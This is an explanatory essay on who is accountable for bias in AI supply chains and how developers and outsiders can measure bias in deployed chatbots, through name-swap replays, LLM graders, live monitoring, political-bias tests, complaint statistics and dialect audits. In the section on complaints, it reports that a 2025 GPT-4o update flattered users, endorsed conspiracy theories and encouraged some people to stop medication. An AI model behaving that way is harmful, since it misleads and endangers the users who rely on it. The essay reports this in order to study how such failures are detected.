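One objection is that an AI product has too many makers for anyone to be responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She revisited those barriers for machine learning with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since become harder because the makers are now separate companies. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see. It knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but often nobody beyond them.

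For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

One engineer, for example, built translation demos from other people's components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it came from an open-source project. He thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations, and he expected any engineer in the field to know about bias already. Each of these beliefs is understandable, but if everyone involved shares them, nobody checks the translations for bias.

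The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common this attitude is today. But one participant's company had cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its software unethically. A company near the start of the chain can evidently act on how its software is used further down, at least once it knows about the use and its reputation is at stake.

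The objection also depends on the mistaken assumption that each party's responsibility shrinks as more parties share it. If a court relies on faulty transcripts of African American speakers, the developer can answer for the software's error rates and the court for using the transcripts without correcting them, and neither failure excuses the other. Cobbe and colleagues themselves want regulators to work out who controls which part, and to concentrate on the parts that determine the outcome. They don't conclude that nobody is accountable.

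It is hard in practice to find out who did what. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the conventional practices that let companies isolate and correct a fault. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as still relatively underdeveloped, which supports Raman and colleagues' request for a record.

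Cobbe and colleagues suggest that developers adopt the "know your customer" checks used in banking and ask who is buying access and why. They admit that these checks would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Those steps would still include the recruitment agency in the earlier example and many other deployers that deal directly with a developer.

### Open-weight models

Some developers, such as Meta with Llama, publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no record of what people ask these copies and can't correct the copies. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said of open-source software that "the whole point is you can't control that".

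Anthis and colleagues report a similar argument from critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. The critics said that developers can't guarantee the safety of models that other people can substantially modify. This is a good objection to demanding guarantees, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to test a model for bias before release and publish the results next to the download. Developers can do that without seeing how anyone uses the model, and they can update the results when anyone discovers a new bias.

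An open-weight developer can't monitor use, so others would have to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they allocate responsibility for harms. For open models, this could mean that the companies that run them for customers do most of the monitoring, since those companies can see the requests. Raman and colleagues' definition of a provider already covers platforms such as Together AI and Hugging Face.

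Developers also have options between full control and none. One company in Widder and Nafus's study released its machine learning software both as an ordinary open-source project and as a download that required an email address. A participant preferred the second version because the company could stay in touch with its users. A developer of an open model could also require an email address and use it to send warnings. The warnings would not reach people who gave false addresses or got their copies from someone else.

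Open release partly makes up for the loss, because outside researchers can test the model without asking permission. But this only helps if someone runs the tests, and researchers still won't see real conversations. A developer that releases a model openly has chosen to give up control, often for good reasons, so it seems fair to expect it to test the model more thoroughly beforehand.

### Leaving it to the user

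Developers pass some of the burden to users through usage policies, which forbid certain uses, and through notices that tell people to check the answers. The notices make sense for facts, because a user can look up a date or a court case. But a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't check whether it would have told a man to ask for more. She could repeat the question under different names, but the replies vary by chance, so she would need nearly a hundred answers under each name to detect even a 60–40 difference reliably. Developers can't reasonably use a notice to make her responsible for something she has no practical way of finding out.

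If a developer's usage policy forbids fully automated hiring decisions and a company makes them anyway, the company deserves more of the blame. But a policy that nobody enforces protects the developer better than it protects applicants, and enforcing it requires some knowledge of what customers are doing. The policy may settle which of the two companies pays, but the applicants never agreed to it, so it can't cancel what either company owes them.

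Users have responsibilities when they use a model to judge other people. A manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot and interviews its top five is using it much as a deployer would. Similarly, EU law excludes only personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. The manager can't measure the model's average bias but can decide not to use its ranking as the shortlist.

### Small companies and licensed engineers

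Large companies can afford monitoring and disclosure more easily than small ones, so heavy duties might strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Raman and colleagues take this concern seriously, but they reject exempting smaller models, because even a basic statistical formula can discriminate badly when a lender uses it.

They would instead scale the duties to how severe the harm could be, how many people and which groups it would affect, whether people can avoid the system, and what resources the company has. A small company whose software helps allocate organs for transplant would still face close scrutiny. Duties on developers can also save small deployers money, since one good test by the developer may spare hundreds of customers from paying for their own.

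In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes putting pressure on individual engineers instead of companies. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors need one to practise medicine. They would have to complete standard training, show competence and follow technical and ethical rules written by their profession. Colleagues or members of the public could bring complaints to a professional tribunal, which could end an engineer's career.

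Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in the tools' training and testing and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that under a licensing system, engineers could refuse an order to release such a product because obeying it would be malpractice.

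A professional duty would help with a problem that Widder and Nafus found. One of their participants said that he had no time set aside for thinking about responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A duty would give such an engineer a reason to raise the issue and some protection against an employer who didn't want to hear about it.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineering is ready for professional standards, because the field is young and its members don't agree on what good practice is. Sharma replies that this is why it should become a profession, since shared institutions would force it to mature. Choi's doubt is hard to answer for fairness, because some standards of fairness conflict mathematically. A tribunal that punished an engineer for violating equal precision might be punishing them for achieving equal error rates. Licensing bodies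 also have a history of protecting their members from competition, a risk that Sharma acknowledges and tries to design around.

Sharma also concentrates on how engineers build a product, and regards inspecting the finished one as inadequate and too late. This focus fits poorly with the evidence that many biases appear only in use. Licensing would do more to support continuing duties if its rules also covered conduct after release. A tribunal wouldn't need a complete theory of fairness to discipline an engineer who found that a hiring model was marking women down and helped to conceal it.

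## How can a developer measure bias in live use?

A developer can't tell from a single conversation whether the user's sex or race made a difference, and nobody can read millions of conversations to find out. In their 2024 study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues replayed real requests under different names and had another language model compare the replies. Their results are for models that are now old, but OpenAI was still using a version of the method in July 2026.

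### Replaying requests under other names

A developer can test a model for bias by changing the name in a request, as researchers have done with job applications. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent thousands of fictitious job applications, and applicants with names like Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than applicants with names like Lakisha or Jamal. A researcher can't approach the same employer very often without arousing suspicion, but a developer can send the same request to its own model a thousand times.

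ChatGPT can get a user's name from Memory, which saves facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, where users describe themselves. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers could therefore take a stored request, attach a different name and generate the reply a user with that name might have received.

They replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message, and the rest of the original conversation would no longer fit. This avoids the mismatch but misses any bias that builds up over a long exchange.

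ChatGPT Plus subscribers made the requests in late 2023 and the first days of 2024. A language model sorted about 11.4 million of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants. Only 30% of the requests fitted any of these tasks, so the researchers also drew a random sample from chats of every kind. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, with names typical of women and men and of four racial groups in the United States. They varied only the user's name, so the results concern first-person fairness.

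### Counting stereotypes in both directions

The grader model, GPT-4o, received each request with two replies. It had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an early version, the researchers told the grader which reply had gone to whom. It then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The researchers also ran every comparison twice, once in each order, in case the grader favoured whichever reply came first.

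Some pairs will look stereotyped by luck, as in the "ECE" example. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases. For a request x,

h(x) = h_F(x) − h_R(x),

where h_F is the probability that a random pair of replies fits the stereotype and h_R is the probability that it fits the reverse. The overall score is the average of h(x) across requests. If names make no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero, however often each kind of pair turns up.

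Suppose a developer grades 10,000 pairs and finds 60 forward stereotypes and 45 reverse ones. The net rate is 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. The standard error is roughly the square root of 60 + 45, or about 10 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval is about −0.05% to 0.35%. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't rule out chance. With the same rates in a million pairs, there would be 6,000 forward and 4,500 reverse stereotypes. The interval would shrink to about 0.13% to 0.17%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size, the developer would need about 37,000 pairs.

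A developer needs fewer pairs when reverse stereotypes are rare. Across the 66 tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found them only about a tenth as often as forward ones. A count of 17 forward and 2 reverse stereotypes in 10,000 pairs gives the same net rate of 0.15%, but the standard error is only about four pairs, so the bias is clear. These calculations treat every pair as independent, so a developer that draws several pairs from each request, as OpenAI did, will need somewhat more.

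In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also had the grader rate GPT-4o mini's replies for accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality, and found no significant differences by gender or race.

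An average over all chats can be badly misleading for a particular product. A company that built a bedtime-story app on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had a rate more than twenty times the figure for random chats. Averages can also hide biases that cancel out, for example if a model steered women towards nursing in some requests and men in others. The researchers rarely found requests where the model reversed the usual stereotype, but a developer monitoring a new model would have to check again.

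The same method showed that post-training made these biases three to twelve times smaller. In one example, the user asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer to "Melissa" described a ratio of adults to infants, while its answer to "Anthony" was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both of them the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One such pair proves nothing by itself, but the score combines a great many pairs.

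Stereotype rates also depended on how the model received the name. They were about twice as high when the name was in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, although the worst tasks were largely the same for both. A test therefore has to imitate the product closely. Eloundou and colleagues published the text needed to reproduce Custom Instructions, but outsiders couldn't fully simulate Memory, so their tests might have detected only about half of the bias.

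### Differences nobody thought to look for

Asking about stereotypes can only reveal differences that the grader recognises as stereotypes. The researchers therefore also used the grader to search for differences that they had not named in advance:

1. They gave it seven requests at a time, each with a reply from "Model A" and one from "Model B", and asked for any consistent differences. In fact, both came from the same model under names from two groups.
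2. They repeated this many times and merged suggestions that meant the same thing.
3. The grader then checked a large set of reply pairs for each remaining difference.
4. They kept only the differences that passed a strict test of statistical significance, because anyone who tests many differences will find some by luck.

GPT-4o mini's replies to female names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, replies to female names were more likely to have a female main character, at 52.7%. The simpler language could be patronising, while the choice of main character may be harmless or even welcome.

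Human raters often disagreed with the grader about such features. They agreed with it on which reply used simpler language in only 58% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In another test, a user had asked for software similar to ImageNow. The grader rated one list of products as certainly more technical, while people leaned slightly towards the other. The grader may have been right, since most people don't know what the products do. Eloundou and colleagues call these results a proof of concept, and a developer should probably treat them as leads to investigate.

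### Can a language model judge stereotypes?

The accuracy of the main stereotype score depends on the grader. To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate a small sample of reply pairs, about 50 for gender. For each racial comparison, the raters were split evenly between the two groups being compared.

| Comparison | Correlation between grader and people | Agreement on direction |
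|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

Agreement on direction is the cruder measure, because many pairs had scores close to zero and could easily fall on either side of it. Still, the grader was much better at judging gender stereotypes than racial ones, so the study's low racial scores are weaker evidence of fairness than its low gender scores.

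The researchers also tried Llama and Claude models as graders and concluded that they didn't agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for the Hispanic and White comparison, the largest Llama model had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, about twice that of GPT-4o. With so few pairs, this could be luck, but it suggests that a developer should consider different graders for different groups.

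A larger sample reduces the effect of random grading errors, but not systematic ones. Random mistakes that are equally common in both directions only add noise, which averages out over many pairs. But if the grader doesn't recognise a certain stereotype about Hispanic people, it will miss that stereotype however many pairs it grades. Only a check against human judgement, preferably including people from the group concerned, can reveal this.

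Using a model as grader protects privacy because fewer people need to read private chats. OpenAI removed identifying details, used only chats where its rules permitted the analysis, and published only aggregate numbers and general descriptions. The crowd workers saw requests from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. These protections also mean that nobody outside the company can repeat the exact analysis, and that people never directly checked the grader on the private chats that most of the results came from.

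### From hard prompts to ordinary use

By 2026, OpenAI had turned the study into a shorter test. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test has more than 600 difficult prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini's answers to them showed a lot of bias. The user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and the model greets them. The user then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. GPT-4o compares the replies to male and female names, looking for harmful stereotypes.

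OpenAI divides the resulting score by ten because the prompts are about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic. It reports the result as "harm_overall", the difference in biased answers that it expects between male and female names. If a model scores 2% on the test, OpenAI reports 0.2%.

Dividing by ten would be reasonable if every model were ten times as biased on these prompts as in ordinary use, but there is little reason to expect that. OpenAI chose the prompts for the weaknesses of one older model, and a new model may have different ones. Suppose the old model scored 5% on the hard prompts and 0.5% in ordinary use. A new model might have learned to avoid stereotypes in requests like these, and score 1% on the test but 0.4% in ordinary use. OpenAI would then report 0.1%, a quarter of the true figure. In other cases, the reported figure could overstate the bias. Dividing by ten doesn't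 affect the ranking of models, so the score can still show which does better on the 600 prompts.

The human ratings that support GPT-4o as a grader were of replies by 2024 models, and newer models may express stereotypes in subtler ways. The test also compares only male and female names, so it can't show whether racial bias has changed. And developers can drop such a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, has no top-level section on bias.

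OpenAI already has a better way to estimate ordinary behaviour. For the same GPT-5.6 card, it forecast how often the new model would produce disallowed content, such as harassment. It sampled real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a replacement for the last reply in each, and used an automatic grader to label the new replies. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. To check the procedure, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through it and compared the results with GPT-5.5's actual record. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare violations.

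A developer could do the same for bias by replaying recent conversations with the new model under male and female names, then repeating the measurement on new conversations after release to check the forecast. This would replace the assumed factor of ten with evidence. Estimating a net rate near 0.1% with any precision would take tens of thousands of pairs, which should be feasible for a company that collected 1.1 million requests for its 2024 study.

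### Monitoring live traffic

Occasional studies can miss a bias that appears after an update or when people start using a model for something new. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* recommends continuous monitoring. The developer samples live requests and replies, taking more where the risk is higher, and runs a fast classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to flag replies that seem stereotyped. The developer tracks the rate of flags over time, alerts staff if it gets too high, and in critical applications automatically restores the last version it considered fair. The guidance treats any public-facing application as high-risk, so a general chatbot would need continuous monitoring. The guidance describes how such a system should work but reports no results from a real one.

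According to the guidance, fast classifiers raise more false alarms, but it gives no figure for how many more. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is biased, and a classifier catches 95% of biased replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million replies, it will correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 biased ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

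Such a classifier is still useful, because it cuts a million replies down to about 11,000 that a better model or a human reviewer can examine. If the second check is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 90% of the replies that both flag will be biased. But the share of replies that the classifier flags greatly overstates the rate of bias, at 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The developer can correct for the known error rates, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly change the estimate. If the developer assumes that the classifier flags 1% of harmless replies when it actually flags 1.1%, the corrected estimate will be about twice the true rate.

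*AI Insights* suggests separating real changes from ordinary variation with control charts, which factories have long used to spot faulty production. The developer works out a normal range from past results and responds when the rate stays outside it. With the classifier above and a sample of 20,000 replies a day, the developer would expect about 219 flags on a normal day, with a normal range of about 175 to 263 under the common rule of three standard deviations. If the true rate of biased replies doubled, the daily count would rise only to about 238, well inside that range. The weekly count would rise from about 1,530 to 1,660, just above the upper limit for a week. A developer that looks only at daily figures could therefore miss a doubling of bias for a long time.

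The rate of biased outputs can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Stories are more prone to stereotypes than most other outputs, so the rate could rise in a week when many schools set a story-writing exercise. To check whether the model or its use has changed, a developer can also run a fixed set of requests every week. If bias rises in live traffic but not in the fixed set, people are probably using the model differently.

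Restoring an older version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if users have changed. It also removes the update's improvements. Calling the older version "fair" means only that it passed the tests the developer ran. Sometimes it may be better to withdraw one feature, as Google did with Gemini's generation of pictures of people.

The classifier's bigger limitation is that it examines one reply at a time. It can flag a story that ridicules an ethnic group, but it can't detect a 60–40 split like the one in the "ECE" example, because each of those replies looks harmless on its own. A developer therefore needs both live classifiers and regular name tests, and user complaints may reveal cases that both miss.

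### Political bias

Developers have worked hard to measure political bias. A name test is of little use for this because the slant is usually in the question or the answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 American political and cultural topics. The versions on immigration, for example, included a neutral question about the border's role, an angry liberal one calling border enforcement racist, and an angry conservative one saying the country was being invaded.

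GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions drew them further from neutrality than angry conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. No model scored zero, but neither did the sample answers OpenAI had written as examples of objectivity, so a small score doesn't necessarily indicate meaningful bias.

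OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of live traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. It acknowledges that this figure is lower because political questions are rare, but it doesn't give their share. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political replies were biased if one reply in 100 concerned a political question, and 10% if only one in 1,000 did. The rate among political replies is much more informative for people who ask about politics.

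Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of Republican healthcare policy and one for an argument in favour of Democratic policy. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

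The differences among the top five may not mean much. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which told Claude to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably affect the result, so the set-up could partly explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5. Llama 4 did much worse even with its system prompt.

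Because a Claude model might favor Claude when grading it, Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader. The two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other in only 85%. But language models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the two graders differed on a sample of 250 prompts. The largest gap was in their grades for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked. Claude's grading seems closer to what even-handedness means, but the disagreement shows that a model's score can depend a good deal on which model grades it.

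OpenAI's grader needs a standard of objectivity to judge each answer against. Anthropic's method avoids this by comparing two answers, but when the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that makes both cases sound equally good may score perfectly and leave users misinformed. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but its even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

Paired requests are also hard to use on live traffic. Replacing "Brian" with "Ashley" leaves the rest of a request unchanged, but turning a question about gun control into its political opposite means rewriting it. The rewritten question may differ in tone or difficulty as well as politics, and then the developer can't tell which difference changed the answer.

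A developer can also ask users whether they perceive bias. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. Hall suggests that companies measure such perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. People can perceive an accurate answer as biased because they dislike it, so a developer that followed user ratings alone might make its model more popular but less accurate. Still, the developer has good reason to check its own grader if it detects almost no bias and most users disagree.

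### Measuring fairness without knowing who the users are

Name tests help protect privacy because researchers choose the names and don't need to know the sex or race of whoever wrote the request. But they only show how answers to the same request change with the name, and people from different grops don't send the same requests. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect biases caused by differences in writing style or topic. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English, a bias that changing the name on a well-written request wouldn't reveal. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect often affected answers when names did not, which makes this limitation more serious.

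To find out whether Black users get worse answers, a developer needs to know, at least roughly, which users are Black. Most chatbot companies don't ask users their race, so they may never discover that a group gets worse service. But asking would create a store of sensitive information that could leak, that a government could demand, or that the company could use for advertising.

As a compromise, a developer can infer users' groups from their names or writing. This avoids asking them questions, but it means labelling people without their knowledge, and the labels will often be wrong. Wrong labels also make bias look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and the developer labels 80% of each correctly. If one group gets bad answers 20% of the time and the other 10%, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, and the developer needs nearly three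 times as many replies to detect it. It is also hard to infer disability or sexual orientation from a name.

Developers can use invented profiles to test for bias without collecting more data about users. Eloundou and colleagues point out that Custom Instructions can describe any kind of user, so a developer could add "I use a wheelchair" to thousands of stored requests and look for changes in the responses. This test shows how a model responds to people who state their disability, but not how it responds to people who never mention it but ask different questions because of it.

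The remaining option is to ask volunteers for their demographic details, following the advice of Raman and colleagues to collect little sensitive data and store it separately. Where the law permits, a developer could invite a random sample of users to state their race, sex or disability for research, use the answers only to calculate averages, and then delete them. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people with the most reason to fear exposure will probably refuse most often.

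Such a panel would also have to be large. A developer that looked at one reply per person would need about 3,800 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group gets bad answers 12% of the time and the other 10%. If the smaller group made up 1% of users and one in twenty agreed to take part, the developer would have to invite more than seven million people. OpenAI has enough users for that, but most companies don't, so they would have to rely on invented profiles and on tests by the developer whose model they use.

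## What can people outside the company detect?

A developer that monitors its own model also decides what to measure and what to publish. Users, journalists and academics can check its work, but they see much less than the developer does. A user has one set of answers and nothing to compare them with. A researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times, but usually doesn't know who the real users are, what the company has instructed the model to do, or when the model last changed.

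### Why complaints miss most bias

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users noticed within days that it flattered them. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. So many users posted examples that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this success was partly luck. The flattery affected nearly everyone, and the screenshots were funny or alarming enough to spread.

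Most statistical bias can't be seen in a single answer or shown in a screenshot. If a chatbot suggests slightly lower salaries to women, no one answer looks wrong. Raman and colleagues give erasure, where a system leaves a group out, as another harm that user reports miss. A "report bias" button would probably collect reports of open insults and of accurate answers that somebody disliked.

It would be more useful to ask about problems users can observe, such as the chatbot misunderstanding a question or refusing to answer. Someone who writes in a dialect can tell that a shopping assistant ignored their question, even if they don't know that it would have answered the same question in standard English. Someone who adds up the reports and knows something about who sent them can then see whether these problems are more common for some groups than others.

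Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that pooled individual reports about a particular AI product. Among the best-known incident databases, the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and the OECD's monitor collects headlines, but the entries are mostly news events, which can involve any AI system. When Dai and colleagues checked, the latest entry concerned police in New Orleans who had used banned facial recognition software. Counting such stories reveals very little about how one chatbot treats its users.

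Two American systems show why pooling reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. This may help the customer, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints as a whole have never led to enforcement or new laws, even though academics have found worrying patterns in them. Officials who run the vaccine reporting system VAERS do little about a single report and instead look for side effects that people report unusually often. Bias in a chatbot is more like a rare vaccine side effect than a bank's mishandling of one account.

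Who collects the reports also matters. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix what it finds, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A charity or regulator can put pressure on the developer, but knows almost nothing beyond the reports. A large customer is somewhere in between. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects doctors' reports about an AI note-taking product. The hospital system can complain to the supplier and change how its own staff use the product.

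### A test for a stream of complaints

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers describe a way to find a mistreated group from complaints. It compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users, and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the first share is more than β times the second. The system's administrator chooses β.

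Suppose a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users and files 30 of the first 150 complaints. If its members had the same experience as everyone else and complained as readily, we would expect 15 complaints from them, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 1 in 5,600.

That figure is correct only if the administrator planned to look once, after 150 complaints. In practice, people keep checking as complaints arrive. If an ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced looks at the growing data raise that chance to about 19%, and someone who never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm. Waiting for a fixed number of complaints would avoid this, but more people would be harmed in the meantime.

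One of the two solutions that Dai and colleagues offer works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each complaint coming from the group. After each complaint, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − βm),

where x is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 if it didn't, m is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the stake. With β = 1, m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the money grows by 45% when a complaint comes from the group and shrinks by 5% when it doesn't. If the group really files 10% of complaints, the gains and losses balance on average. There is then at most a one-in-twenty chance that the money will ever reach $20, however often the administrator looks.

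With 30 complaints out of 150, the administrator would have about $147. The target is $20 for each group tested, so this would raise an alarm even if the administrator were watching seven groups. The actual method also adjusts the stake as complaints come in.

A more serious problem is that some people complain more readily than others. Suppose members of the group are twice as likely as other users to report a bad experience. Even if the chatbot treats everyone equally, the group will file 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the complaints. That is about 27 out of 150, and chance would produce 30 or more about a third of the time, so 30 complaints from the group would be little evidence of unequal treatment.

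The opposite case is more worrying. If members of the group are half as likely as others to complain when harmed, they could suffer twice as much harm and still file 15 complaints, the same number as a fairly treated group. People who write poor English, or who don't expect the company to listen, may well be in this position.

Dai and colleagues give a simple correction. If a group is over-represented in complaints by a factor of at least β, and reports at most b times as often per case of harm as the average user, its true rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. A group with 1.75 times its share of complaints that over-reports by at most 25% is therefore harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average. But an administrator can't estimate b from the complaints alone and would need other data, such as a survey of users who hadn't complained. The administrator also needs to know each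 group's share of users, which many chatbot companies don't know and outsiders can hardly guess.

The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in order of arrival and checked whether any of 29 age and sex groups accounted for more than twice its expected share of them. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies confirmed the pattern only later. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and they acknowledge that a real administrator would have needed doctors' case reports to think of it.

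Their other case study is closer to the fairness problem, but they had to simulate the complaints. They used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders and counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on which rejected applicants complained. The first group it flagged had about 1.7 times the average rate of harm. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

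A faster version of the test was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and applicants with the worst finances complained most, the groups it flagged first had an average rate of harm only 5% above normal. The test can therefore correctly flag a group for complaining unusually often even when the group's rate of harm is barely above normal.

Both case studies also concern events that people notice. A patient knows about chest pain and an applicant knows that the bank said no, even if neither knows why. The method could also work well for refusals, misunderstandings and rejected job applications. But a user who gets a slightly less ambitious list of careers doesn't know that anything has happened, so there is no complaint to analyze.

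### Eight ways to evaluate a system

Complaints are only one source of evidence. Raman and colleagues sort eight kinds of evaluation by when they happen, whether the data are real or made up for the test, and who usually does them. The last column describes what each kind can reveal about bias.

| Evaluation | Stage | Data | Evaluator | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Before release | Synthetic | Internal | Gaps between groups on standard questions |
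| Bug bounty | Before release | Synthetic | External | Particular faults that outsiders are rewarded for finding |
| Historical data | Before release | Natural | Internal | Unequal results on past cases |
| Compliance audit | Before release | Natural | External | Breaches of a stated rule |
| Simulations | After release | Synthetic | Internal | Different treatment of invented users |
| Public red teaming | After release | Synthetic | External | Failures that people provoke on purpose |
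| A/B testing | After release | Natural | Internal | Differences between two versions in real use |
| Incident reporting | After release | Natural | External | Harms that people notice and report |

Only incident reporting gives outsiders natural data about a released system, and it has all the problems described above. Outsiders can also study published records of past use, as Raman and colleagues mention. These records can reveal erasure because nobody has filtered them for obvious harm. A developer can also replay private conversations under different names, as OpenAI did.

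The categories are approximate. Most academic audits of chatbots test a finished product with invented questions, so they most resemble public red teaming, but they look for average differences instead of spectacular failures.

### What outside audits have found

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used software to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts into the Amazon app by hand.

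Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in those three dialects than in standard American English. The clearest failure involved the verb "to be", which speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out. When the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 answers wrong (6%). When the researchers asked "This jacket machine washable?", it usually searched for other products instead of answering, and it failed on 25 of 36 prompts (69%).

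An ordinary shopper is very unlikely to discover this. Someone who asks about washing a jacket and gets links to other jackets will probably conclude that Rufus isn't very good, and won't think to repeat the question with the word "is" added. The audit also identified a specific problem for Amazon to fix, which an average score for each dialect would not have done.

The researchers warn that their results show only bias against text in a dialect, and that showing bias against the people who speak it would require prompts from real speakers. The software also left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the originals.

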